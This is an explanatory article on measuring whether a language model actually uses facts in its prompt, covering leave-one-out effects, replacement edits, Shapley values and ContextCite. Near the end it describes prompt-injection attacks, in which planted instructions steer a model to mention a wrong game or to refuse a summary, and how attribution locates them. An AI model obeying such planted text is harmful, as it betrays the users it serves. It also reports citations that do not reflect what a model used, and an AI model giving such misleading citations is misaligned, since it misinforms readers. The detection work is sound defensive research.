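# Testing whether a language model uses a given piece of information in its input

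## What it means for a model to use a fact in its input

A language model takes in text and calculates how likely each possible next piece of text is to follow. In chat assistants and search tools, the model's prompt usually includes the user's question along with other text, called the context, such as retrieved documents, standing instructions and earlier turns of the conversation. The model's response may be based on something in the context, on parametric knowledge (what the model learned in training and can state without the context), or on a guess.

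A model's output can look the same whether or not the model used a fact in its input. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, give the example of a model that names Berlin as the capital of Germany and cites a retrieved document saying so. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have produced the answer from memory and then cited a document that agreed. Researchers have built tests to distinguish such cases, and nearly all rely on a few facts about how a model computes its output.

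### From prompt to probability

Software cuts the prompt into tokens, which are whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector, and updates these vectors through a stack of layers. The intermediate numbers are the model's activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, describes the vector at each position as a running total to which every layer adds. In the transformer, the architecture behind today's assistants, two kinds of component add to this total. Attention carries information between positions, and MLP blocks transform the vector at each position separately.

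An attention module contains several heads that work in parallel. In each head, the vector at position t produces a query, and every position t′ open to it produces a key and a value, all of them vectors too. The head compares the query with each key and converts the results into weights that add up to one:

weight(t, t′) = softmax over t′ of (query at t · key at t′) / √d

Here d is the dimension of the query and key vectors, and softmax turns a row of scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head then takes the weighted sum of the values, applies one more linear transformation, and adds the result to the vector at position t. In a model that generates text, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) points out that the model can therefore produce the next token only from the vector at the last token of the prompt. Since MLP blocks don't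 move information between positions, anything the context contributes to the first token of an answer must reach that vector through attention.

A final step converts that last vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. The probability of a whole response is therefore the probability of the first token given the context and the question, times the probability of the second given the context, the question and the first token, and so on (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024, *ContextCite*). Products of many small numbers are awkward to handle, so researchers add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give a response probability of 0.36 and a log-probability of ln 0.36 = −1.02. A response with probability 1 has a log-probability of 0, and less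 likely responses have more negative values. To score one sentence of a long answer, the tester holds the earlier part of the answer fixed and adds the log-probabilities of only that sentence's tokens.

### Use as a difference to the response

Suppose, to invent a case, that the context contains the sentence "The launch has been moved to Friday" and the user asks for the day of the launch. With the sentence in place, the model gives the answer "Friday" a probability of 0.90. After someone deletes the sentence and leaves everything else alone, the probability is 0.05. The log-probability has dropped by

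ln(0.90 / 0.05) = ln 18 = 2.89.

That drop is evidence of use in the sense that most of the literature adopts, which is counterfactual dependence. A model uses a fact if its response would have been different, or less likely, had the fact been absent or different. When the tester removes one source (one unit of the context, usually a sentence or passage) and keeps the rest, the resulting change in log-probability is the leave-one-out effect. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, write it for source s as

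log p(response | question, context) − log p(response | question, context without s).

The effect is a difference of logarithms, so it measures the ratio of two probabilities. A fall from 0.018 to 0.001 also gives 2.89, although the model was already very unlikely to give that response. The effect is therefore best read alongside the two probabilities.

Removing information can also make an output less likely without changing its content. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, make this point about training data by comparing a model with one trained without a certain document. In their example, the original model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometers. If the model trained without the document answers "At least 3,000 kilometers", the content has changed and the document counts as a contributor, but if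 it answers "3,475,000 meters", only the wording has changed. A measure based on probability registers both changes. In an appendix, they extend the comparison to prompts by considering what the output would have been without the source in the context, and the same difficulty arises. For example, deleting an instruction to reply in one word might make the bare answer "Friday" much less likely without changing which day the model names.

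A model can use a fact, in this sense, to a greater or lesser degree, so any cutoff between used and unused is a convention. In one analysis, Cohen-Wang and colleagues call a source relevant if removing it changes the probability of the response by a factor of at least two. Liu and colleagues instead use a statistical outlier test to find the sources whose effects are far above the rest. The launch sentence, with a factor of 18, easily meets the first criterion.

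### Present, attended to, decodable

A prompt can contain a fact that doesn't help any model. In *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, O'Connor and Andreas (2021) imagine a text that gives a user's hashed password and then begins to state the password itself. A hash is a scrambled string that is easy to compute from the password but practically impossible to reverse. In the classical mathematical sense, the hash is extremely informative because very few passwords would produce it. A predictor that could try every password could find those candidates. No known efficient predictor can do this, so including the hash makes the next token no easier to predict.

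They therefore work with usable information, a quantity from earlier work by Xu and colleagues that is defined relative to a class of predictors. It is the average prediction error (the negative log-probability of the true next token) of the class's best predictor without the context, minus that of its best predictor with the context. For the hashed password, the difference is zero.

O'Connor and Andreas trained models of the GPT-2 design on Wikipedia text and altered the more distant part of the context. Shuffling all of its words removed 41% of the usable information for the first 256 tokens that followed, and 84% for the next 256. Changing only the order of the sentences removed 17% and 14%. Shuffling words within groups of three removed 14% in the nearer range, even though such a shuffle can turn "man bites dog" into "dog bites man". Much of the information a human reader would get from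 a text evidently did little to help these models predict. The models were small by present standards, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold for current ones, but the distinction between the information a text contains and the information a model can use for prediction applies to any model.

If a head at the last position puts most of its attention weight on the token "Friday", that does not establish that the model used the word. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for explanations of model predictions, cites several studies against this inference and suggests that it fails because earlier layers have already mixed other tokens into a position by the time a head weighs it. The vector at "Friday" may by then carry information about the launch, and the vector at the full stop may carry the day. The weight is also only one factor in the formula for what the head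 adds, so a large weight on a value vector close to zero adds almost nothing. Later layers may also cancel what the head adds.

Activations can also contain a fact that is missing from the answer. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) gave small open models prompts that assign the value "apple" to one key and "banana" to another, with filler text after each, and then ask for the first key's value. The models often named the wrong one. On those failed trials, the researchers trained an activation probe, a small classifier that reads a property from the model's internal activations, to recover the correct value from the final layer. For Qwen2.5-3B with 256 tokens of filler, the probe succeeded 74% of the time, against about 2% by chance. The tasks were artificial, and Karim and colleagues leave open whether the same thing explains failures on ordinary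 documents. Conversely, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), a study of image models that count objects, reports positions in the middle layers where swapping the activations flipped the prediction, although probes recovered little about the count from them.

### Causing a response and supporting it

A source can change a response without supporting it. If the model had answered that the launch was off, the launch sentence might well have caused that answer, through a misreading of "moved", without supporting it. Worledge and colleagues introduced the terms corroborative attribution, which identifies the sources that support a response, and contributive attribution, which identifies the sources that caused it. They originally defined contributive attribution only for training documents, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues apply it to the context. Whether a document supports the sentence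 "The capital of Germany is Berlin" doesn't depend on which model wrote the sentence, but whether the document caused the sentence does, because a model that learned the fact in training may not have needed the document.

Citations in AI search tools are the most common place where people confuse a document that supports an answer with one the model used to produce it, because readers tend to assume that a supporting citation shows where the answer came from. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the cited document is among those retrieved, supports the statement and had a causal impact on it. In their experiment, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful.

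Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the experiment with tighter controls in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. In one case, a model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. They then copied four words of the answer into another of the prompt's five passages, a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, and ran the model again. The answer stayed the same, but the citation moved to the cartoon summary. Across 371 cited claims on one set of Wikipedia-based questions, the citation moved to the passage with the planted words in 52 cases (14%), and it never moved to that passage without them. On questions about general web pages, the planted words moved the citation in 2.9% of cases.

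This directly measures how the citation marker behaves. It shows that word overlap can determine where the marker goes, which is a good reason to distrust the marker as evidence. Testing whether the original answer depended on the Ledger article would require removing the article.

### Necessity and sufficiency

A source is necessary for a response if removing the source makes the response disappear or become much less likely. It is sufficient if the model still gives the response when everything else in the context is removed. Barez and colleagues define the same two terms for parts of the network, where a component is necessary for a behaviour if removing it ends the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs with only that component active.

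DeYoung and colleagues turned the pair into scores for pieces of input text. Their comprehensiveness score measures how much the probability of the original prediction falls when the evidence is removed, which for the launch sentence is 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85. Their sufficiency score measures how much it falls when only the evidence is kept, so a score near zero means the evidence is enough on its own.

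Neither necessity nor sufficiency implies the other, as *Large Language Models are Demonstration Pre-Selectors for Themselves* (2025) proves for worked examples in a prompt. In the launch example, if two notes both give Friday as the day, each may be sufficient without being necessary, which is the problem of redundancy. If one note puts the launch a day after the review and another puts the review on Thursday, both are necessary and neither is sufficient.

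Whether a fact in the input is necessary or sufficient also depends on what the model already knows. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) measures the sufficiency of a body of evidence by how often a given model answers correctly from it, so the same evidence can be enough for one model and too little for another. Most models can name the capital of Germany from the question alone, so no sentence in the context can be necessary for them. The day of an invented launch is in no model's training data, which makes it a convenient test case, though an easier one than many that come up in practice.

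### What a local test leaves out

The figure of 2.89 comes from testing one model on one prompt and one response. Such a test does not show that the model usually picks up changed dates, or that it would have done so had the notes been longer. O'Connor and Andreas's percentages, by contrast, are averages over a large body of text, for models trained separately on each kind of damaged context, so they cannot show whether a given sentence mattered to a given answer.

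Many local tests are also approximate, mostly to save compute. Calculating exact leave-one-out effects takes one run of the model with the full context and one more for each source, so a context of 98 sentences needs 99 runs. Liu and colleagues point out that for long contexts, this can take orders of magnitude more compute than generating the response. Researchers therefore estimate the effects using fewer runs or runs that need less compute, and judge the estimates by how well they match the exact effects. An estimate can be wrong about what removing a sentence would do. Exact calculation avoids this error, but it measures only the effect of removal and doesn't show how the sentence had its effect.

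A full mechanistic analysis would in principle trace the route from fact to answer by identifying the attention heads that carried "Friday" from the notes to the end of the prompt and the later components that turned it into a prediction. Researchers call such a set of components and connections a circuit. The route matters because different routes can produce the same 2.89. One model might link the launch to its new day, while another might copy the most recent weekday in the text. Deleting the sentence hurts both equally, but if "The review is on Tuesday" is added at the end of the notes, the second model gets the launch day wrong. Someone who knew the route could predict that failure, whereas a removal test finds it only if the tester happens to try such a prompt.

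In practice, mechanistic work falls well short of this ideal. Barez and colleagues warn that an analysis may find one real causal path and miss others that contribute to the same behaviour, and that the work takes a lot of computing and researchers' time. Two runs of the model provide much of the evidence needed to answer a narrower question, whether the launch sentence mattered to this one answer.

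## Removing or changing the fact and measuring the difference

The simplest way to find out whether a model used a fact is to edit the fact out of the prompt, run the model again and compare the two outputs. This requires no knowledge of the network's internals. The hard parts are choosing the edit and knowing what the comparison can miss.

### Scoring the old response or sampling new ones

To calculate a leave-one-out effect, the tester keeps the response that the model gave and scores it under two prompts:

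1. Append the saved response to the original prompt, run the model once, and record the probability of each token of the response.
2. Delete one source and leave everything else alone.
3. Append the same response to the edited prompt, run the model again, and record the probabilities again.
4. Add up the differences in log-probability over all the tokens.

Written out token by token, with question q, context C, source s and response tokens r₁, r₂ and so on, the formula given earlier becomes

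effect of s = Σⱼ [ log p(rⱼ | q, C, r₁ … rⱼ₋₁) − log p(rⱼ | q, C without s, r₁ … rⱼ₋₁) ]

A positive effect means that the source made the response more likely, and a negative effect means that it made the response less likely, as an old note still giving Thursday as the launch day might. Researchers treat the sign differently. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) ignores it because a change in either direction shows that the response depended on the removed word. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) sets negative effects to zero, which suits a search for sources that made the model's answer more likely.

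Some versions, including the one in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026), divide the total change in log-probability by the number of tokens in the response so that long and short responses are comparable. This can hide a strong effect on a single word. If deleting the launch sentence lowers the log-probability of "Friday" by 2.89 and leaves the other 19 tokens unchanged, the average drop is only 0.14.

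The formula conditions each token on the response so far, so earlier tokens can also reveal the fact. If the model wrote "The launch is on Friday, so bring your badge on Friday", deleting the launch sentence from the input makes the first "Friday" much less likely but hardly affects the second, which the model can copy from the first.

The tester can instead have the model generate new answers, sampling, say, 20 responses to each prompt and counting how many name Friday. With the probabilities from the launch example, the expected counts are 18 and 1. Counting answers by content ignores differences in wording and shows what the model answers instead of Friday. It also works with commercial models that return text without token probabilities. However, this method needs many more runs, and sampling noise easily hides a small effect.

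### What to put in the fact's place

Deletion is only one possible edit, and other edits answer slightly different questions.

| Edit | What replaces "The launch has been moved to Friday" | Question answered |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Nothing | How likely would the response be if the sentence were absent? |
| Padding | Blank tokens of the same length | The same, with all other text in its original position |
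| Neutral filler | "The launch has been widely discussed" | Did the day matter, or just the presence of a sentence about the launch? |
| Contradictory value | "The launch has been moved to Monday" | Does the answer follow the day that the sentence gives? |

Deleting the fact moves all the later text to earlier positions and can leave "It" in a following sentence such as "It was going to be Tuesday" with nothing to refer to. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) avoids the shift in position by leaving the text in place and stopping the model from attending to the chosen tokens.

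Padding also preserves positions, but *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects* (2025) notes that training software normally hides padding from the model, so padding that the model can see is unfamiliar input. The choice of filler can greatly affect the result. In *OmniTrace* (2026), a study of models that handle text, images, audio and video, hiding one random passage behind blank tokens lowered log-probability by 0.03 per response token. Replacing every token vector in the passage with the same average vector lowered it by 1.70, which makes each response token about 5.5 times less likely. The drop was the same whichever passage was replaced, so it reflected damage from the edit rather than the model's use of that passage. The choice doesn't always matter this much. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reached the same central conclusion when it replaced zeroed vectors with padding tokens in a comparison of attribution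 methods.

Replacing the fact with a contradictory one, such as changing "Friday" to "Monday", gives the most specific result. A damaged prompt might make "Friday" less likely for many reasons, but it would rarely make the model answer "Monday". If the answer does switch to Monday, the model evidently read the day from the edited sentence. If the answer stays at Friday, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may have used another sentence, answered from memory, or read the new value and rejected it.

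### Changing the treatment in medical evidence

*Faithfulness vs. Safety* (Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues, 2026) used 203 questions about clinical trials, each asking whether an outcome is higher, lower or the same under one treatment compared with another. Each question came with reports of the relevant randomised trials and an answer from expert reviewers. The researchers replaced one treatment's name throughout the question and the reports with a made-up word such as "blirbex", an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object such as a SIM card, or a toxic or illicit substance such as mustard gas. They left the trial results unchanged. They then ran nine models on the resulting 809 records, with and without the reports.

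The models chose "uncertain" more often and matched the experts less often when the reports were missing. When the reports were present, changing the treatment made little difference. Even with an instruction to be sceptical, the average increase in "uncertain" answers stayed below 0.13 for every model. In one response about an HIV trial, the model planned to subtract the standard group's percentage from the "ladder" group's and did not question "ladder" as a treatment.

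Removing the reports changed the models' answers, so the models were using the reports. Changing the treatment while keeping the results barely changed the answers, so the models' prior knowledge about ladders or mustard gas had little influence when trial results were provided. A deletion test alone would have shown that the reports mattered, but not which part of them.

These rates cover many questions, so answers that flipped in opposite directions could cancel out. A local test would compare the paired responses to one question. Mo and colleagues also changed both the question and the reports, so their result doesn't show what a model does when the evidence is about a different treatment from the one in the question.

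### Deletion and replacement can disagree

*Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) compares deletion with replacement on the same claims. For replacement, the researchers took a number or date that appeared in both a model's answer and the retrieved passages it was written from, changed it to a false value throughout the passages, and asked the model the same question again. They counted the claim as coming from the passages if the new answer used the false value, and from memory if it kept the original. Six open models with up to 14 billion parameters kept the original value in 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims that this test could decide.

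They then checked whether leave-one-out effects would have identified the same claims. Leave-one-out had an AUROC between 0.541 and 0.667. AUROC is the probability that a method ranks a random claim from memory and a random claim from the passages in the right order, so 0.5 is chance. Their explanation is that deleting a passage removes support for every possible value at once, while substituting a false value forces the model to choose between values. If the model can use another passage or its memory instead, deletion has little effect, whichever source the claim came from.

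Replacing a fact has its own problems. How often a model keeps the old value depends partly on how implausible the new one is. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, 4.6% of claims kept the old value when the false date was 2 to 5 years away, 8.2% at 18 to 40 years, and 16.3% at 120 to 200 years. An earlier version of the test also left passage titles unedited, so a passage headed "2016 Summer Olympics" might give the year as 2029 in its text. A model could take the old value from the title and appear to be using its memory. This mistake roughly doubled the measured rates.

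Even if the model switches to the new value, it may not have needed the passage to give the original answer. The same Qwen model could produce 220 of the original values without any passages, yet it followed the edited passage in 191 of those cases. In the unedited prompt, its memory and the passage agreed, so either may have been enough to produce the answer.

### When two sentences give the same answer

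The same difficulty arises within the context. Suppose the launch notes end with "See you all on Friday". The probability of the answer "Friday" now depends on two sentences:

| Sentences kept | Probability of "Friday" | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Launch sentence and sign-off | 0.92 | −0.08 |
| Sign-off only | 0.88 | −0.13 |
| Launch sentence only | 0.90 | −0.11 |
| Neither | 0.05 | −3.00 |

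The leave-one-out effect of the launch sentence is ln(0.92 / 0.88) = 0.04, and that of the sign-off is ln(0.92 / 0.90) = 0.02. The effect of removing both is ln(0.92 / 0.05) = 2.91. Someone who tested only single sentences would conclude that neither mattered, although together they make the answer 18 times as likely. Philosophers call such an outcome overdetermined because more than one cause was enough on its own to produce it.

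A common remedy comes from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value divides a joint payoff among the players. Here the players are the n sources, and v(S) is the log-probability of the response when the context contains only the sources in the set S. The Shapley value of source s is

φ(s) = Σ over sets S without s of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with s) − v(S) ]

The Shapley value of a source s is the average gain from adding it, taken over every order of adding the sources to an empty context. Two sources can be added in two orders. The launch sentence adds ln(0.90 / 0.05) = 2.89 when it comes first and 0.04 when it comes after the sign-off, for an average of 1.47. The sign-off adds ln(0.88 / 0.05) = 2.87 when it comes first and 0.02 when it comes second, for an average of 1.44. The two values add up to the joint effect of 2.91, as Shapley values always do.

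Both sentences now receive credit, but Shapley values alone don't show whether sentences are redundant or depend on each other. In another case, one note puts the launch a day after the review and the other puts the review on Thursday. If the probability of "Friday" is 0.90 with both notes and 0.05 otherwise, each note has a Shapley value of 1.45, almost the same as in the redundant case. But each has a leave-one-out effect of 2.89, compared with 0.04 and 0.02 for the redundant sentences. The two measures are therefore best read together. Small leave-one-out effects with large Shapley values point to redundancy, while large leave-one-out effects that add up to more than the joint effect point to sources that depend on each other.

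Exact Shapley values also require a score for every subset of sources. Ten sources have 1,024 subsets, and a context of 98 sentences has about 3 × 10²⁹. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026), which applies the method to retrieved documents, therefore treats it as feasible only for a small number of documents.

### Redundancy in real documents

Documents given to models often repeat facts. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) examined questions about long documents with charts and tables. In about a fifth of the questions from one benchmark, the document also stated a required fact outside the place the benchmark listed as its source. This was true of 14 of 26 questions about financial reports.

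They then gave four models six-page extracts containing such copies and covered parts of the text. Of the answers that were correct with nothing covered, 76–94% stayed correct with only the listed source covered, but only 20–53% did with every known copy covered. Depending on the model, 41–56% of the answers stayed correct after the first edit but not after the second. Covering random lines of the same total area changed at most about 10% of the answers. The percentages come from only 25 to 32 questions per model, all chosen because the fact appeared more than once, but the gap is large in all four models.

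Copies of the fact can be hard to find. Yuan and colleagues count a passage as a strict copy only if it gives the same value for the same thing. "See you all on Friday" doesn't mention the launch, so a search for strict copies would miss it. Searching for the word "Friday" would find it, along with every unrelated Friday in the notes. In their experiments, covering every block of text that contained a key word or number hid three times as much of the page as covering only blocks that a model had checked. It also changed whether the answer was correct in 9.5% of control cases, compared with 3.3%. Covering text can't identify which copy the model read, and neither can the difference between 1.47 and 1.44.

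Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, propose RISE, a score meant to handle redundancy. It credits each part of the context only with information about the output that the rest of the context doesn't supply, then rescales the credits to add up to one. In their example, a person asks the way to a café, A gives directions, and B repeats them. They argue that a good explanation should credit A and give B almost no credit. RISE can't do that, because A and B each add nothing once the other is known, so it treats them alike. One of the paper's corollaries states that exact duplicates both receive zero, which is the same problem leave-one-out has.

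The results agree with this reading. In 30 tests on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, with overlapping passages in the prompt, RISE and leave-one-out had identical averages on both reported measures. Both did far better than attention weights, which spread credit across the overlapping passages. In 20 separate question-answering examples with repeated or reworded text, attention handled duplicates best, scoring 0.29, compared with 0.50 for RISE and 0.73 for removal-based scores (lower is better). The study therefore gives little reason to prefer RISE to leave-one-out when the context contains repetition.

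Ranking the user's question alongside the evidence makes the evidence look unimportant, because a model can hardly answer a question it hasn't received. In one example, removal gave the question 92% of all credit. Rescaling the effects to sum to 100% is also risky. The leave-one-out effects of the launch sentence and the sign-off would become 67% and 33%, which looks like a full account of the answer, although the effects add up to only 0.07 out of 2.91.

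### The objection that edited prompts are unnatural

A prompt with half its words missing, or with a run of padding in the middle, may be unlike anything in the model's training data. Researchers call such an input out of distribution, and they worry that the model's output changes more because the text is strange than because the fact is missing.

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) argues, against one version of this worry, that the cause of the change is clear for a given trained model: the tester replaced some words and the prediction moved. The paper objects instead to how people interpret the result. People expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from data to treat as evidence. But the model had no data to learn from for text unlike its training data, so its output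 there depends heavily on its designers' choices and on accidents such as its random starting weights. The paper gives the example of a model trained to judge the sentiment of single words. If the tester replaces the word with a mask token, every edited input is the same lone mask. That input never occurred in the sentiment data, so every importance score depends on a prediction that the data did nothing to shape.

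To test how much the type of edit matters, one study removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens from inputs to two text classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa. On one sentiment dataset, replacing token vectors with zeros lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.45 percentage points more than inserting mask tokens did. The study recommends training models on edited inputs as well as normal ones, which improved accuracy on edited text by up to 22.9 points. But retraining produces a different model, so it can't explain why an existing model gave a particular response.

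The strength of the objection depends on the edit. Meeting notes without a launch sentence are still ordinary meeting notes, and the model has probably seen many like them. The objection is much stronger for edits that remove scattered words, remove most of the context or insert special tokens.

The advice to use mask tokens applies to BERT, which learned to fill in masks, but doesn't carry over to models that generate text from left to right. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that such models have no trained representation of missing information. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) nevertheless uses a mask token and claims that it avoids out-of-distribution effects. Measurements in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, 2024) suggest that it doesn't.

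### Replacing words with fluent text

To make edits that read like normal text, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh trained other language models to replace some of the words in a sentence with fluent wording that should shift its classification toward the opposite label. They counted an edited sentence as out of distribution if the tested model gave it a lower probability than 99% of the original sentences. The table shows their results on film-review sentences for two versions of Google's Gemma-2b, one fine-tuned for the task and the other a general instruction-following model. The ranges cover three ways of choosing which words to replace.

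| Edit | Out of distribution, general model | Out of distribution, fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent text, Pythia editors | 1.3–2.6% | 0.4–1.3% |
| Fluent text, GPT-J editor | 6.4–10.9% | 0.7–2.0% |
| Deletion | 19.9–81.4% | 0.3–2.3% |
| Blocked attention | 62.6–80.9% | 0–0.1% |
| Mask token | 93.3–98.5% | 0–0.5% |
| "Unknown word" token | 97.3–99.8% | 0.6–1.8% |

Fluent replacement clearly produces more normal text than deletion for the general model, which is closer to the assistants people use. But these edits replaced 10% to 50% of the tokens in a single sentence, so the deletion figures probably overstate the problem for someone removing one whole sentence from a long document.

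Fluent replacement also tests something different from removal. An editor that turns a favourable review into an unfavourable one replaces the original evidence with opposite evidence. The result shows whether the model responds to that opposite evidence, but not what it would have done with no evidence. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh acknowledge further limits: they tested only classification, rewriting long texts requires substantial resources, and the editor's changes may flip the answer because of a quirk in the tested model.

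An edited sentence can be fluent but implausible. Ye, Nair and Durrett (2021), in *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals*, tested a model that had correctly answered "yes" when asked whether two films were both documentaries. They changed "documentary" to "romance" for each film separately and for both together. The model answered "yes" every time, so it evidently wasn't comparing the genres, although two common attribution methods had highlighted those words. The edits were grammatical and the result is informative, but Ye and colleagues concede that one of the edited films, a romance about smoking, is unlikely.

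More capable models may notice that a replaced fact is false. In the date-replacement experiment, Abbas and colleagues found 140 answers from the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, about a quarter of its records, that reported the false value, gave the true one and objected to the source. The 7-billion-parameter version did so once. Fluent text therefore avoids strange wording, but a model may still notice strange content. Using an invented launch date avoids that problem too.

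### Controls, repetition and groups

The best control for a measured effect is an edit of the same type and size, in a similar place, to text that shouldn't matter. If deleting the launch sentence lowers the log-probability by 2.89 and deleting an equally long sentence about parking lowers it by 0.05, deletion itself has little effect. For a replaced value, the tester can change the date of an unrelated event and check that the launch day in the answer stays the same. The tester should also use the same type of edit for every source being compared, because results depend on whether one masks or replaces, as *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) notes.

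Responses also vary without any edit. When Yuan and colleagues gave GPT-6.1 Sol identical inputs twice, 3% of its answers to control questions changed between correct and incorrect. A fall from 18 answers in 20 to 1 in 20 is much larger than this variation. The difference between 0.92 and 0.88 would need about 450 samples from each prompt to reach twice its standard error. The edit also needs repeating, with Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday in turn, because one of those days may happen to fit another line in the notes. Abbas and colleagues drew one false value per claim, so their error margins don't include the variation between false values.

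When several sentences convey the same information, testers need to remove them in groups. They can start by removing the whole context. If the response remains just as likely, no source or combination of sources was necessary for it, although the model may still have read a fact that it also knew. If the response becomes much less likely, testers can remove all the sentences that state or hint at the answer together, and then one at a time. Testing every group is impractical for long contexts, since 98 sentences already form 4,753 pairs. Testers must therefore choose groups by judgement or fit a surrogate model to a random sample of removals. A surrogate model is a simple formula that predicts the response's log-probability from which sources are present.

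## Estimating the effect of removal with fewer runs

Exact leave-one-out testing needs a separate run for every source, because each deletion creates a new prompt, and the runs get longer as the context grows. Liu and colleagues count about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token that a model reads. For a model with P parameters and a context of n sources with T tokens each, exact testing therefore takes about

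2PT × n(n − 1)

operations, so doubling the number of sources roughly quadruples the work. In the English part of TyDi QA, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia articles, Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted 166 sentences per article on average and 872 in the longest.

### Fitting a formula to random removals

ContextCite, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues released in 2024, started this line of work on language model prompts. It removes about half of the sources at a time and works out afterwards which of them mattered:

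1. Save the model's response and draw some random subsets of the sources, keeping each source with probability 1/2.
2. Run the model on each reduced context and record p, the probability of the saved response.
3. Convert each p into a logit, ln(p / (1 − p)).
4. Fit a linear formula that predicts the logit from which sources are present, and use its weights as the scores.

The formula is

predicted logit = b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

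where d is the number of sources, and vⱼ is 1 if source j is present and 0 if it is missing. The conversion to logits matters because a probability must lie between 0 and 1, while a sum of weights can take any value.

With 98 sources the formula has 99 unknown numbers, so ordinary regression would need at least 99 runs and would save nothing. ContextCite instead uses LASSO, a form of regression that minimises

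(1/2m) Σ (actual logit − predicted logit)² + λ Σ |wⱼ|

over the m runs. The second term charges for every non-zero weight, which pushes the weights of unimportant sources to exactly zero (λ is 0.01 in the released version). If only k of the d sources matter, the number of runs needed grows in proportion to k × log d, according to a standard result that Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite. Lengthening the context then adds little to the cost, provided that the response still depends on only a few sentences. Using their factor-of-two criterion for relevance, they found that this was usually so, even in long contexts.

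In ContextCite's main example, Llama-3-8B answers a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences, and the method uses 32 runs. Two sentences account for nearly all of the effect. In a plot of the logits for further random subsets of the context, the points fall into four clusters, one for each combination of the two sentences being present or absent. The effect of removing both is about the sum of the effects of removing each one alone, so a linear formula can describe it.

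The tester can use the same runs for every sentence of the response, because each run gives the probability of any part of it. On a reading-comprehension dataset, the fitted formula predicted the effect of removals less accurately when the sources were single words instead of sentences, perhaps because a statement depends on many words at once and words depend on each other more than sentences do.

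### Two measures of the scores

Cohen-Wang and colleagues judge a set of scores by how well it predicts real removals. Their first measure, the top-k log-probability drop, is

log p(response | full context) − log p(response | context without the k highest-scoring sources)

A larger drop means the method found sources that mattered more. For k = 1, no method can beat exact leave-one-out, which by definition picks the source with the largest drop.

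The second measure, the linear datamodeling score, tests all the scores together. The tester draws new random subsets of the sources and adds up the scores of the sources in each. The measure is the Spearman rank correlation between these sums and the probabilities the model assigns to the response when given each subset. It equals 1 if the sums rank the subsets in the same order as the probabilities do, and is near 0 if the sums are uninformative. Park and colleagues devised it in 2023 for attributing predictions to training data.

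The main tests covered Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets: TyDi QA, HotpotQA (questions that require facts from several short documents) and CNN/DailyMail (news articles to summarise). With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat exact leave-one-out, gradient sizes, text similarity and averaged attention weights. The attention weights came close on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. Using up to 256 runs could improve ContextCite further. ContextCite also did better in a smaller test on Llama-3-70B.

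Exact leave-one-out effects, which took 166 runs on a typical TyDi QA article, can score worse than ContextCite's estimate from 32 runs without containing any error. Leave-one-out effects describe the removal of one source, while both measures remove several sources together, except in the top-1 drop. ContextCite also learns from random half-contexts, the same kind of removal that the linear datamodeling score uses.

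### Finding planted instructions

Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in a document that the model will read, gives a more practical test because the tester knows which sentence is the culprit. Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time. The rate varied between attacks, and the largest set had the best result:

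| Model | Attack | Size of test set | Planted text ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | Written by hand | 20 | 90% |
| Phi-3-mini | Strings found by automatic search | 22 | 85% |
| Llama-3-8B | Automatically optimised wrapper around an instruction | 91 | 98.9% |

In one of the misses, a planted instruction told the model to mention 10-ball pool in an answer about a Japanese pool player. The model gave much the same answer as it otherwise would have and added the wrong game, so most of the response still depended on the real article. The planted sentence ranked in the top three but not first.

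In another case, an attacker's string was meant to make the model refuse to summarise an article about Tupper Lake in New York. ContextCite gave the highest score to a genuine sentence about a Vietnam War protester who set himself on fire. The model refused even without the attacker's string. The test counted this as a failure, although ContextCite had apparently found the real cause.

### What the formula does with a repeated fact

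The launch notes with the sign-off "See you all on Friday" have only two relevant sources, so it is possible to fit the formula to all four subsets. Without the LASSO penalty, the best fit is

predicted logit = −1.77 + 2.80 × (launch sentence present) + 2.59 × (sign-off present)

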